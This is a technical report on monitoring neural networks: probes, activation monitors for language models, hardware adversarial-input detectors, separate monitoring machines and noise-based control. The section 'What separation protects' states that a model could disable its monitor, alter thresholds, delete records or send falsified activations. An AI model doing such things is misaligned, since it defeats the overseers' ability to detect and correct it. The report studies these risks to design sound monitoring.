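To train a probe, researchers run labelled examples through the watched network, save the activations, and adjust the probe's weights so that its probabilities move towards the labels. Suppose the first case should have been a "no", so its probability was 0.62 too high. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight for A falls by 0.1 × 0.62 × 1.0, or 0.062, the weight for B falls by 0.031, and the constant falls by 0.062. The probability drops to 0.59, and many more such steps would lower it further. Training the probe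 doesn't change the watched network's own weights.

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained probes on three language models with 4 to 8 billion weights, some to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and others to detect spam among text messages. Khatri took activations from four depths in each model and four positions in the text, and trained both linear probes and probes with one or three hidden layers. Accuracy ranged from 74% to 87% on the reviews and from 91% to 99% on the messages. Numerical differences between machines hardly affected accuracy when the text stayed the same.

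These properties are easy to detect, since a person could read them from the text. Khatri also lists probes that other researchers have built for deception, truthfulness and high-stakes conversations, and cites work by Kramár and colleagues and by Cunningham and colleagues on probes that check production systems for misuse. Probes are attractive mainly because they need little extra computation. The language model computes the activations anyway, so a linear probe adds only a few thousand multiplications to the model's billions.

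Accuracy can make a probe look better than it is. If seven messages in eight were ordinary, a probe that labeled every message ordinary would be right 87.5% of the time. Researchers therefore often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If two spam messages score 0.9 and 0.6 and three ordinary ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the spam message scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold or on how common the property is, so a probe with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when the property is rare.

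A linear probe also can't detect every pattern. Suppose the property holds when exactly one of two units is active, with activations of 0 or 1. The probe's total must be positive when either unit is active alone, so w1 + b and w2 + b are both positive, and so is their sum, w1 + w2 + 2b. The total must be negative when neither unit is active, so b is negative. Subtracting b from this sum therefore makes it larger, so w1 + w2 + b is also positive. But that is the total when both units are active, which must be negative, so no choice of weights and bias works. A probe with a middle layer can detect this pattern, provided it reads the right layer of the network at the right point in the text.

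### Whether the activations add anything to the text

Reading activations is useful only if they contain information that a monitor can't get more easily elsewhere. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tests this on up to four language models of 12 billion to 32 billion weights.

The researchers gave each model questions with two possible answers, once normally and once with pressure towards one of them. In one task, the model judged whether the writer of an online post had behaved badly, and the pressure was a hint from the user. In the other, the model decided whether to accept a proposed software change, and the pressure was an instruction to accept, planted in a tool's output. They kept the cases in which the model gave the answer it was pushed towards. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered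 differently without the pressure.

These monitors are more powerful than linear probes. Each one is a set of LoRA adapters, small trained additions to the language model's weights, which switch on only after the original exchange has finished. The adapted model then uses the internal states from that exchange to answer a yes-or-no question about it.

For comparison, Oldfield and colleagues trained other monitors on altered copies of the exchanges. In one copy they reworded the text, in another they put the conversation into a single message without changing any words, and in a third they added an opening instruction saying that the conversation was a replay. Each change altered the model's activations, but the monitors still had to predict what had happened in the original. The table shows the lowest and highest averages across the four models.

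| What the monitor used | AUROC | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.96–0.98 | 0.89–0.94 |
| Same words in a single message | 0.95–0.97 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Same conversation with an added instruction | 0.95–0.97 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Reworded text | 0.87–0.91 | 0.59–0.79 |
| Gap between the model's scores for the two answers | 0.92–0.96 | 0.77–0.90 |
| The model without monitor training | 0.64–0.80 | 0.36–0.46 |

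The original activations consistently performed best, but they never beat the strongest altered copy by more than 0.014 in AUROC. Running the words of the exchange through the same model again could therefore recover most of what the monitors detected. Rewording lowered performance far more, particularly on the measure in the last column, which drops when many alarms are false. The gap between the model's scores for its two possible answers also performed well, perhaps because a close decision is easier to change.

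A preliminary test by Oldfield and colleagues on one of the models largely ruled out one explanation, that the monitors can't read much beyond the text. They added a random vector to the model's activations at the position of its final answer and trained monitors to report whether the vector had a positive or negative sign. They chose the sign at random, so the text held no clue to it, but the monitors succeeded.

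The original activations helped more when rewording the question changed the model's behaviour. One would expect this, because the general meaning of the text is a poor guide when the outcome depends on small details of wording. Oldfield and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from Ashuach and colleagues, who used a model's activations for just a description of the nouns and names in the text to predict fairly well whether the model would answer correctly.

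These results weaken the case for activation monitoring but don't settle it. The models gave one-word answers without written reasoning, and nobody had trained them to hide anything. If a model carries out a long task and controls what it writes, there might be a larger gap between what its text reveals and what its activations reveal. Developers most want a monitor to work in that situation, which still needs to be tested separately.

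### Why reading a property doesn't show that the network uses it

Suppose the small network had a third middle unit, C, which copied the first input but had a weight of zero on its connection to the output. A probe could read the first input perfectly from C, even though changing C would not affect the output. Similarly, the monitor in Oldfield and colleagues' preliminary test could read the sign of the random vector, although the sign had no bearing on the answer.

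The probe may also have learned something that accompanies the property. If all the deceptive examples in a training set are longer than the honest ones, a probe can score well by measuring length. Testing it on examples that break this link, such as short lies and long truths, can expose the problem, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the property.

To test whether a network uses the information a probe reads, researchers have to intervene. They can change the activations along the probe's direction, leave everything else as it was, and check whether the network's behaviour changes as expected. A large change may also disturb other things, so a convincing test compares its effect with that of random changes of the same size.

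A monitor that only raises alarms can often rely on activity that correlates with what it is meant to detect, provided that the correlation lasts. A supervisory processor that strengthens pathways must also identify which activity contributes to good ideas. If it reinforces units that are active during good ideas but don't contribute to them, it may increase that activity without producing more good ideas.

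Correlations are most likely to fail on data unlike the training data, and a linear probe's output doesn't show when this happens. The example probe had weights of 2 for A and −3 for B, so if A's activation reaches 10 while B's is 0, the total is 20 and the probability is above 99.9999%, even if the training data contained nothing similar. The clothing classifier similarly gave near-certain scores to items it had not been trained to recognize.

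Further training of the network can also make a probe inaccurate. The probe's weights fit the activations of one version of the network, and training can change where the network represents the property. This would be a constant problem in Thaler's generator, where the modules keep learning while the thalamobot monitors them. Someone would have to retrain the probe, or at least keep checking it against new labelled examples.

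Running a range check alongside the probe would help detect extreme activations. In the example, if the recorded maximum for A were 2, the check would reject the value of 10. But if a new kind of deception produces activations within the normal ranges, and the probe associates them with honesty, neither the check nor the probe will detect it.

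## What separate hardware gains and costs

Thaler favors a second machine because a large generator uses most of a computer's memory and processor time. A monitor on the same computer can run only intermittently, so it may miss a valuable pattern that appears between its turns. If the monitor runs continuously, the two programs have to exchange huge data structures, which delays its judgments. A second machine relieves the shortage of computing power, but he argues that an ordinary network link would have to carry billions of bytes to report a single state of the generator, so he prefers to convey the state by filming a screen.

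### The camera link in numbers

A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels, the size in Thaler's example, takes up 640 × 480 × 3 = 921,600 bytes. At 30 frames a second, that is about 28 megabytes (MB) a second. Gigabit Ethernet, a standard wired connection long before 2015, carries up to 125 MB a second, more than four times the rate these images require.

The camera still needs a data link to send its frames to the second machine, and the screen needs one too. The cable to a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels that refreshes 60 times a second carries about 373 MB of picture data a second. Plugging that cable straight into the second machine would give that machine a cleaner picture than a camera can.

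In his experiment with 10,000 byte-copying modules, Thaler reduces the data by displaying each module as a single shade of grey, which needs one byte. The table compares this with fuller reports on the same modules, which use four bytes per number.

| What the generator reports | Size of one state | At 30 states a second |
|---|---|---|
| One grey value per module | 0.01 MB | 0.3 MB/s |
| All 20 activations in every module | 0.8 MB | 24 MB/s |
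| All activations and all 64 weights in every module | 3.4 MB | 101 MB/s |

Gigabit Ethernet can carry even the fullest report from a generator this small. Bandwidth would become a problem if the generator had a billion bytes of state, which would take eight seconds to send. Filming the screen wouldn't solve that problem, because a camera frame holds less than a thousandth of that much data. The camera would work only because the generator's computer had already reduced the state to a small summary, which it could also send by cable.

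The camera can also miss states, which is Thaler's criticism of a shared computer. If the generator runs 1,000 noise cycles a second, a camera running at 30 frames a second takes one picture every 33 cycles. Most screens also refresh too slowly to display every cycle. A cable could carry the grey values from all 1,000 cycles at 10 MB a second.

The advantages of filming are that the generator never has to wait for the monitor and that nothing can travel back through the lens. Any program can get the first advantage by sending its data without waiting for a reply, but a link that physically works in only one direction is less common. Thaler doesn't require a camera, and he also describes two machines that communicate over a network.

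Computing power is a better reason for a second machine than bandwidth. Thaler's 4,800 filter networks would contain about 4.8 million neurons, while the 10,000 byte-copying modules contain 200,000 units, so the filter would be 24 times the size of the network it monitored if it were used on those modules. But a filter that only subtracts one frame from the next would hardly need a second machine.

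### How much data a language model produces

Large language models have the bandwidth problem that Thaler describes. A model might have 80 layers, each of which passes on 4,096 two-byte activations for every token (a word or part of a word). If the model processes 10,000 tokens a second across all users, each layer produces 4,096 × 2 × 10,000 bytes, or about 82 megabytes, a second, and all 80 layers together produce about 6.6 gigabytes.

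Gigabit Ethernet can carry the data from one of these layers but not two. A 100-gigabit link, of the kind found in data centres, could carry all 80 using about half its capacity. At four bytes a token, the text itself takes 0.04 MB a second, about a two-thousandth of the data from a single layer.

A designer can reduce the traffic in several ways:

| What the watched machine sends | Data per second |
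|---|---|
| All 80 layers, every token | 6,600 MB |
| Four layers, every token | 328 MB |
| One layer, every token | 82 MB |
| All 80 layers, last token of each 1,000-token prompt | 6.6 MB |
| One probe score per token | 0.02 MB |

Sending only the activations at the last token of each prompt captures how the model has processed the request, but misses anything that develops while it writes. Sending only a probe's score transfers even less data, but the probe then runs on the same machine as the model, so the first stage of the judgment is no longer separate.

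The choice of which layers to transmit can't depend only on the resources required, because a property may be easy to read in one layer and hard to read in another. A sensible approach would be to record every layer for a small sample of text, find which layer works best for the probe, and then transmit only that layer.

The choice of layer also determines how much time the monitor has to act. Suppose the model takes 10 milliseconds to pass a token through its 80 layers. A monitor that reads layer 20 has about 7.5 milliseconds to respond before the model chooses its next token, but one that reads layer 76 has only half a millisecond. A late response affects a later token instead, and corrections based on old readings can make the feedback loop unstable. The model could wait at every token for the monitor to respond, but a one-millisecond wait would add 10% to the time per token.

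Delay gets much worse if the link has too little bandwidth. Gigabit Ethernet takes about five milliseconds to send the activations from all 80 layers for a single token. The model in this example produces 6.6 GB of activations a second, but the link carries only 0.125 GB a second. After one second of text, the monitor would need another 51 seconds to catch up, so it would have to discard most of the data or fall steadily further behind.

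### Chips that run a detector beside the network

Several groups of hardware designers have tried to shorten the distance between monitor and network by putting both on the same chip or board. They wanted to detect adversarial inputs, images altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. For example, a sticker on a stop sign can make a classifier read it as a yield sign.

*DeepFense* (Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues, 2017) uses FPGAs, chips with circuits that users can reconfigure. Its main detectors, called defenders, are copies of the classifier trained further so that the activations for each class cluster tightly around a central point. After the classifier assigns an image to a class, each defender runs the image through its own layers, rather than reading the classifier's activations, and measures how far its activations are from the central point for that class. Another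 detector rebuilds the image from small patches typical of that class and flags the image if the result is poor.

The system combines the alarms according to how reliable each defender has been. If two defenders flag an image, and their past alarms were right 30% and 40% of the time, the combined probability of an attack is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.58. That exceeds the threshold of 0.5, which neither alarm would reach alone.

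On photographs of house numbers, the AUROC rose from 0.76 with one defender to 0.96 with eight. An FPGA could run all eight at 1,400 images a second, while a small conventional processor could run only one at that speed. These attacks came from an adversary who knew the classifier but not the defenders. Rouhani and colleagues also tested attacks on handwritten digits by an adversary who knew everything. At the stricter of two settings, one defender stopped 46% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 6.9% of ordinary images. Sixteen stopped 84% but wrongly flagged 27.6%, which would be too many for most uses.

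*DNNGuard* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) proposed a chip that shares its processing units and memory between a classifier and a detection network. The chip can give the detection network enough resources to finish first and block a wrong answer before anything acts on it.

*Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) instead reads the classifier's own activity, tracing the path of units that contributed most to an answer. In the small example network from the start of this report, inputs of 2 and 0 give an output of 2.5, with 0.5 from unit A and 2.0 from unit B. If the method looks for the fewest units that account for at least half the output, it picks B. It then repeats the search one layer back and picks the first input. With inputs of 0 and 8, the path runs through A and the second input.

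Before deploying the classifier, the designers trace the paths of training images that it classifies correctly and merge them into one path for each class. For a new image, the chip measures how closely the image's path matches the merged path for the class the classifier predicted. A small set of decision trees then determines whether the match is close enough.

The most accurate version reached an AUROC of 0.94 on AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier, but it was very slow because ranking the contributions takes a lot of computation and tracing backwards can't begin until the classifier has finished. Another version reduces the computation by comparing each value with a fixed threshold. The fastest version also traces forwards, so it can trace one layer while the classifier computes the next. The table gives the total running time relative to the classifier alone.

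| Method | AlexNet | ResNet18 (18 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Backwards, ranking in every layer | 12.3 times | 195.4 times |
| Backwards, ranking only in the later half | 1.7 times | 47.3 times |
| Backwards, fixed threshold | 1.2 times | 3.2 times |
| Forwards, fixed threshold | 1.02 times | 2.1 times |

On AlexNet, the faster forward version scored 0.03 below an earlier method that also used activation paths, while the slower backward versions scored up to 0.02 above it. Reading fewer layers saved time with less loss of accuracy. When Gan and colleagues applied the slowest version to only the last three layers of AlexNet, the running time fell from 12.3 times to 1.1 times and accuracy barely changed.

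The extra circuits increased the chip's area by 5.2%. Most of the added area was for the circuits' own memory, which kept the tracing from competing with the classifier. These results come from a detailed simulation of the design rather than a manufactured chip.

Gan and colleagues also compared their design with the defenders of Rouhani's group. Even the least accurate version of their design scored 0.11 higher in AUROC, on average, than 16 defenders, and it added 89% less delay than a single defender. They had to rebuild the rival system on their own simulated hardware, so the speed comparison may be unfair to it. Still, the results suggest that reading a network's own activations can be both faster and more accurate than running copies of the network.

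Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) developed DNNGuard into sDNNGuard, which, like DNNGuard, runs the original network and its defence at the same time. The accelerator in *DNNShield* (2022) detects attacks by running the classifier with randomly chosen connections removed, and it varies the share removed from one input to the next. It takes 1.53 to 2 times as long as an unprotected classifier, while the same method in software on a graphics processor takes 15 to 25 times as long.

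In most of these designs, separate hardware means separate circuits or a reserved share of one chip, much as the brain-inspired chip BrainScaleS-2 places a small processor beside its artificial neurons. This almost removes the transmission problem, but a fault in the chip or its power supply can disable both the monitor and the network. The tests involved image classifiers that are tiny by current standards. The extra time rose from 2% on AlexNet to 110% on ResNet18, so a low overhead on a small network may not carry over to a deeper one.

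### Recomputing the activations elsewhere

A second machine can avoid most of the traffic by running its own copy of the watched model. It then needs only the text, at 0.04 MB a second in the earlier example, and can recompute every activation from the text.

In their tests of activation monitors, Oldfield and colleagues replayed the exact prompts and answers through the same model instead of using internal states saved from the original exchanges. Monitors trained on the replayed states performed almost identically to monitors trained on saved ones. The replay has to be exact, though, because changing the format of the conversation slightly reduced the monitors' accuracy.

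That loss is small, so saving computation and memory is a stronger reason than accuracy to keep the monitor on the watched machine. A model keeps a cache of intermediate results for the text it has already processed, and the monitors that Oldfield and colleagues tested are designed to start from that cache. If a conversation has 2,000 tokens and the monitor's question has 20, a monitor on the watched machine processes only the 20. A monitor elsewhere processes all 2,020, about a hundred times as many. It also needs its own copy of the weights, which take up 64 GB for a model with 32 billion weights of two bytes each.

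Sending the cache wouldn't help much. In the example model, it could be 1.3 MB per token, although many models use a more compact form. The cache for the whole conversation would be 2.6 GB, which would take 21 seconds to send over gigabit Ethernet. Replaying only a sample of conversations would reduce the load but could miss the one that matters.

The original activations may still be worth the effort in cases where rewording the question changes the model's behaviour. In these cases, the AUROC of the gap between the model's two answer scores fell by as much as 0.275. Monitors with the original activations also did worse, but they still had the highest average on every model. Oldfield and colleagues don't claim to know why, and they didn't test whether the advantage grows with model size.

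A more basic weakness of replaying the text is that it reveals what the model would normally compute, which may differ from what happened in the original run. If a hardware fault or an outsider changed the activations, the change would not appear in the copy. In Oldfield and colleagues' preliminary test, for example, replaying the text would have identified the sign of the random vector no better than chance.

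The problem is even greater for Thaler's generator, because random noise drives it. A second machine could reproduce its states only if it received the same random numbers or the starting value used to generate them. Even then, the two machines' calculations would have to match in very fine numerical detail.

### When two machines get different numbers

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 is lost to rounding and the total stays at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors often change the order of their additions depending on the batch size, which is the number of requests they are handling together. The same model can therefore produce slightly different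 activations for the same text.

Khatri measured the effect on 768 probes by changing the batch size and the number format. When a probe read the last token of the prompt, only 0.076% of its verdicts changed between two runs, or about one in 1,300. The rate was much higher for probes that read text the model had generated:

| Token that the probe reads | All cases | Same text in both runs | Different text |
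|---|---|---|---|
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Most of the changes came from differences in the text the model wrote. When two words have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can decide which one the model writes, and all the text after it may differ. In bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, changing the batch size led to a different 20th token in a quarter of cases. In float32, which keeps about seven digits, the same change altered neither the text nor any of the 201,960 verdicts.

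A second machine should therefore replay the watched model's actual words instead of generating its own answer. The relevant rates are then those for identical text. At a rate of 0.1%, a service that produces a million verdicts a day would still have a thousand that depended on rounding. Khatri found that such changes went almost equally in both directions, so a monitor gains about as many alarms as it loses, and its overall accuracy hardly changes. At the 20th token, 2.76% of the verdicts had changed, but accuracy differed between runs by only 0.31 percentage points on average.

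Using another number format on the second machine can cause large differences. One of the three models, Gemma-3-4B, failed completely in float16, which can't hold numbers above 65,504. The model's activations exceeded that limit, and 80% of the stored data contained no valid numbers.

The probes performed easy tasks, such as recognising spam, on batches of at most 16 requests. A probe for rare and subtle misuse probably has more cases close to its decision boundary, where rounding can change how they are classified. Khatri also warns that nearest-match methods are more sensitive than probes. Thaler's generator uses such a method to select the module with the lowest reconstruction error. If two modules are nearly tied, rounding could send two copies of the generator into different chains, even with identical noise.

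### What separation protects

One reason to use a separate machine is speed. In software, the path-tracing method of Gan and colleagues took over 15 times as long as AlexNet itself, so a monitor that shares the network's processor can make the network too slow to use. A monitor on its own machine doesn't slow the network, provided that the network doesn't have to wait for the result. This argument hardly applies to a linear probe, which takes very little computation.

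Independence is a stronger argument for separate hardware, but a second machine provides only some of it. It can keep running when the first one crashes, and it can keep a generator's noise from disturbing the critic, but it doesn't make the monitor's judgments independent. Rouhani and colleagues' defenders began as copies of the classifier and could have shared its weaknesses, so the researchers trained each new defender on images altered to mislead the previous one. Gan and colleagues attacked their own design by making an altered image produce nearly the same activations as an ordinary one. Detection became less accurate as the attack matched more layers. Running either detector on separate hardware would not have helped, because the attack is in the data that the monitor has to read.

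Separation is most valuable when the monitored network can act on its surroundings. A language model that runs commands on its own computer might be able to stop a monitoring program there, change its threshold or delete its records. It can't do this on a machine it can't reach. Thaler's camera would be unusually secure, since light travels only from the screen to the lens. But his monitor also sends commands back to change the noise and the learning rate, and this return path needs its own protection.

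The monitor also still depends on the watched machine for its readings. If the model gained control of the software that exports its activations, it could send false, harmless ones, and even an accurate monitor would miss what the model was doing. Replaying the text on a second machine would expose this, although a replay alone can't detect a change to the original run. The monitor could combine the two methods by receiving the activations and recomputing a random sample of them from the text. Khatri found that changing the batch size in bfloat16 typically changed the activations by about 1%, so a 20% difference for the same text would point to a fault, tampering or steering.

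## Steering with noise

The simplest way for a supervisory processor to act on its judgment of a network's activity is to adjust the noise in that network, because one number can set the level for thousands of modules. The processor doesn't need to know which connections matter, but it can't choose exactly what the noise will change.

### Memories, variations and nonsense

Thaler measures noise by the mean synaptic perturbation, which is the average change in a network's weights:

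⟨δw⟩ = Σ (w′ − w) / N

Here w is the trained value of a weight, w′ is its temporary value under noise, and N is the total number of weights, all of which are included in the sum. In his definition, the disturbances are all positive and equal in size. If two of the six weights in the small example network rise by 0.3 each, the mean perturbation is 0.6 / 6, or 0.1.

The signs matter because positive and negative changes cancel out. The last row of this table breaks Thaler's rule that all changes must be positive:

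| Change to the weights | Mean perturbation | Output for inputs 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 |
| Add 0.6 to the first weight into A | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Add 0.1 to every weight | 0.1 | 1.66 |
| Add 0.6 to the first weight into A, subtract 0.6 from the first weight into B | 0 | 0.8 |

The two changes with a mean of 0.1 also have quite different effects. The measure can therefore be used to compare levels of the same kind of noise in one network, but it poorly predicts how strongly different kinds of noise will affect the output.

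Thaler divides noise levels into three regimes. At low noise, the network mostly produces intact memories. Just above a critical level, it produces slightly altered memories that are plausible enough to be useful. At higher levels, it produces mostly nonsense.

He defines the critical level as the one at which the network produces memories fastest. The rate of memories is the overall rate of patterns multiplied by the probability that a pattern is intact. Noise raises the overall rate, because it knocks the network out of one pattern and into another, but it lowers the probability. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the effect:

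| Mean perturbation | Patterns per 1,000 cycles | Chance that a pattern is intact | Memories | Plausible variations | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 98% | 49 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 150 | 90% | 135 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.06 | 300 | 70% | 210 | 75 | 15 |
| 0.08 | 450 | 40% | 180 | 150 | 120 |
| 0.12 | 700 | 5% | 35 | 30 | 635 |

The critical level here is 0.06. At 0.08, a critic would find one plausible variation in every three patterns, but at 0.12 it would find only one in about 23.

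The peak is hard to reconcile with Thaler's claim that a network's output slows when it begins to produce new patterns. If the probability of an intact pattern is falling at the critical level, the overall rate must still be rising there, or their product would already be falling. Total output therefore can't start to slow until the noise is somewhat higher. His claim could still hold for new patterns counted separately. In the table, the 150 plausible variations at 0.08 arrive more slowly than the 210 memories at 0.06, even though total output has gone up. A rhythm filter would have to count the right patterns to detect this slowdown.

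The published evidence for the three regimes is thin. Imagination Engines' *Virtual Input Phenomena* describes a 1995 experiment in which Thaler trained a small network to produce symmetrical shapes, then held its inputs at zero and cut its connections at random. The network mostly produced shapes it had learned until he had cut 20% of the connections, when it produced a less symmetrical one. This is consistent with a threshold, but it is a single sequence from one network, and the cuts were permanent. The share of connections cut can't be converted into a mean perturbation without knowing their weights, because cutting a connection with a weight of 1.0 changes the network more than cutting one with a weight of 0.1.

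Even a uniform noise setting affects some modules more than others. Each byte-copying module in Thaler's experiment had 64 weights. If noise disturbs each weight with a probability of 5%, a module has about three disturbed weights on average. But by chance, about 375 of the 10,000 modules have none, and about 140 have eight or more. Thaler expects and uses these differences. If one module in a chain produces a variation while the rest reproduce memories, the result is a familiar sequence with one new step.

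### The controller's rules

The thalamobot has four main rules for changing the noise:

| What happens | What the thalamobot does |
|---|---|
| The critic finds nothing of merit | Raises the noise |
| Time passes without a useful result | Raises the noise in proportion to the time |
| A good chain forms | Lowers or stops the noise so that the chain can be learned |
| A bad chain forms | Raises the noise enough to break the chain |

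Thaler gives no thresholds or step sizes for these rules. In one passage he says the penalty detector lowers the noise for good chains, but he presumably means the reward detector.

The missing details affect whether the timer works. If the noise starts at 0.02 and rises by 0.01 every 1,000 cycles, then by the numbers in the table above it reaches the critical level after 4,000 cycles and is well into the nonsense regime after 10,000. If good ideas are rare, the network may spend too little time in the useful range to find one. The timer needs an upper limit or a way to start again.

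The effect of raising the noise also depends on its current level. At 0.02, the network is repeating its memories and more noise helps, but at 0.12 it is already producing nonsense and more noise makes the output worse. The critic detects nothing of merit in either case. An anomaly filter could distinguish the two, since memories have a low reconstruction error and nonsense has a high one, but Thaler's rules for raising the noise don't use this information.

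Another solution is to try slightly higher and slightly lower noise levels and keep whichever produces more good patterns. Imagination Engines describes something similar in Thaler's earlier machines, where the critic often adjusted the noise to get as many plausible and useful patterns as possible. This method requires good patterns to appear fairly often. If one appears every 100,000 cycles, the controller would need millions of cycles to compare two noise levels reliably.

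Noise that spreads through the whole generator can break chains that the thalamobot should keep, even when it is raised only to break one bad chain. If each module has a 10% chance of producing the wrong pattern at a given noise level, a chain of eight modules runs correctly only 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). At a 2% chance, it runs correctly 85% of the time.

The noise does lasting damage only if the modules are learning when it is applied. Thaler sometimes wants lasting damage, to make a module forget, and he mentions targeting particular modules for this. He also allows for noise that acts locally. He reports getting the best results by imitating how chemicals diffuse through the brain, but he gives no measurements. Noise that reaches the critic can impair it too.

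### Adjusting noise by its effect

Engineers were already building learning machines with adjustable noise before Thaler's first patent. In the late 1980s, Joshua Alspector and colleagues at Bellcore, a telephone research company, made a small chip that used amplified electrical noise to learn. It worked like a Boltzmann machine, a network whose units switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on their inputs. In a procedure called annealing, the noise started high and then fell, so that the network could explore many states before settling into a good one. In tests, the chip learned within milliseconds to recognise when exactly one of two inputs was on, a pattern that a linear probe can't detect. Thaler's timer, by contrast, raises the noise over time. Annealing also follows a schedule, so it doesn't need a monitor to judge the network's activity.

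In reinforcement learning, a program has to try unfamiliar actions to find out which ones earn more reward. The usual method is to replace some of its actions with random ones. In *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017) instead add random noise to the weights of the network that chooses the actions, and keep the same noise for a whole episode, such as one game. They also developed a controller that measures the effect of the noise.

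Adding noise to the weights makes exploration more consistent. Suppose that a reward lies 20 steps to the right. A program that chooses left or right at random has about a one in a million chance of going right 20 times in a row. But if noise in the weights happens to make the network choose right in every position, it reaches the reward on the first attempt. Plappert and colleagues used a task of this kind and found that noisy weights did much better than random actions as the distance grew. They pointed out that the task is unusually favourable to noisy weights, because the best action is the same everywhere.

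The right amount of noise is hard to choose in advance, since a change of 0.1 in the weights may have little effect on one network and ruin another. It also changes as a network learns. The controller therefore compares the actions of the noisy network with those of the original:

- If the difference is below a target, multiply the size of the noise by 1.01.
- Otherwise, divide it by 1.01.

For a simulated robot, the difference is the root-mean-square distance between the two sets of actions. If the original network sets two motors to 0.5 and −0.2, and the noisy one sets them to 0.7 and −0.1, the distance is the square root of (0.04 + 0.01) / 2, or 0.16. If the target is 0.2, the distance is below it, so the controller increases the noise by 1%. In the Atari games that Plappert and colleagues used, the controller adjusted the noise every 50 steps, so doubling it took about 3,500 steps.

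The design also protects what the network has learned. In the Atari experiments, the noisy copy plays the game while training updates the original weights, so a bad set of random changes can waste a game but doesn't overwrite those weights. Plappert and colleagues also rescaled the activations in each layer to a common range, so that the same amount of noise would suit layers with different sensitivities.

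They tested the method on 21 Atari games, training each version three times on 40 million frames. These are some of the final scores, with exploration switched off:

| Game | Random actions | Noisy weights |
|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 250 | 1,310 |
| Enduro | 1,094 | 1,672.5 |
| Q*bert | 7,625 | 7,525 |
| Wizard of Wor | 2,350 | 1,850 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 |

Noisy weights scored higher than random actions in eight games, lower in eleven and the same in two, though several of the losses were small and some of the wins were large. Plappert and colleagues concluded that noisy weights often outperform random actions. Their learning curves support this better than the final scores do, because learning usually started much earlier with noisy weights.

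The comparison with evolution strategies was more favourable. These also add noise to weights, but learn only from the total score in each game. Plappert and colleagues claimed that their method won 15 of the 21 games with one twenty-fifth of the data, but their table of scores shows 13 wins and two ties, which is still a strong result.

Noisy weights helped most clearly when rewards were rare. With one of the learning methods, only programs with noisy weights learned to swing up a pole or drive a car out of a valley, because programs with other kinds of noise never found a reward. Every program using that method failed at a harder task that involved collecting targets. In another task, programs with other kinds of noise learned to flip a simulated cheetah onto its back and wriggle forward. The program with noisy weights started the same way but then found a better way to move.

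This is good evidence that a controller can keep noise at a useful level by measuring its effect. But the controller reads only the network's actions and doesn't evaluate whether they are good. It keeps the disturbance at a chosen size, while Thaler's critic is supposed to change the noise according to how good an idea is.

*Switching Isotropic and Directional Exploration with Parameter Space Noise* (2018) argued that adding equal noise to every weight can be inefficient in large networks, where many random changes do nothing useful. It proposed adjusting how much different weights vary and which ones vary together, and switching between periods of broad exploration and periods of using what the network has learned.

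### Noise in the training of language models

Researchers have recently applied the same idea to language models that learn to solve maths problems. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to a problem, checks them, and trains the model to favour the better ones. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from that problem. More varied answers make this less likely.

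The usual way to get variety is to raise the temperature setting, which makes the model's choice of words more random but can't change which word is most likely. If two words have scores of 2.0 and 1.0, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, and 62% and 38% at a temperature of 2. Noise in the weights can change the scores, so the second word may become more likely than the first.

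*Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to a copy of the model and keeps the noise fixed while the copy writes an answer. The original model then learns from the results. Because the two models would write different answers, a correction adjusts how much each word counts in the original's training. If the copy gave a word a probability of 40% and the original gives it 10%, that word counts a quarter as much. The correction raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 74.3% to 76.9%.

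They also compared ways of controlling the noise. One followed the rule of Plappert and colleagues, with adjustments after each batch of problems. Another had the original model write two trial answers to each problem before the noise was set. If the answers were more alike and more confident than usual, the noise went up. The table shows the average share of problems solved on the maths tests:

| Noise during training | Solved within 2 attempts | Solved within 256 attempts |
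|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 74.7% |
| Fixed | 43.6% | 77.1% |
| Adjusted after each batch | 42.5% | 75.1% |
| Adjusted using trial answers | 44.1% | 79.5% |

Adjusting the noise after each batch removed most of the benefit that fixed noise had given. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the delay between measurement and adjustment, because a batch of hard problems could raise the noise just before a batch of easy ones. The trial answers avoided this delay but slowed training by about 8%. They also gave the controller information that Thaler's rules leave out. Similar, confident answers suggest that the model is repeating itself and needs more noise.

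Noise can help a model find rare solutions while making its typical answer worse. In a test of fixed noise on a smaller model, the share of problems solved on the first attempt fell from 33.8% to 31.9%, while the share solved within 256 attempts rose from 72.0% to 72.5%. That trade is worthwhile only if there is a reliable way to pick out the right answer, as there is for maths problems with known answers but not for most new ideas.

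The amount of noise can also be learned separately for each weight. Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, set it with the formula

σ = 1 / √(λ(h + δ))

where σ is the size of the noise, λ controls the overall level, h estimates how sharply the training error curves when that weight changes, and δ is a small constant. For example, if λ is a billion, a weight with h + δ = 0.1 gets noise of 0.0001, while one with h + δ = 0.001 gets ten times as much. Sensitive weights are therefore disturbed less.

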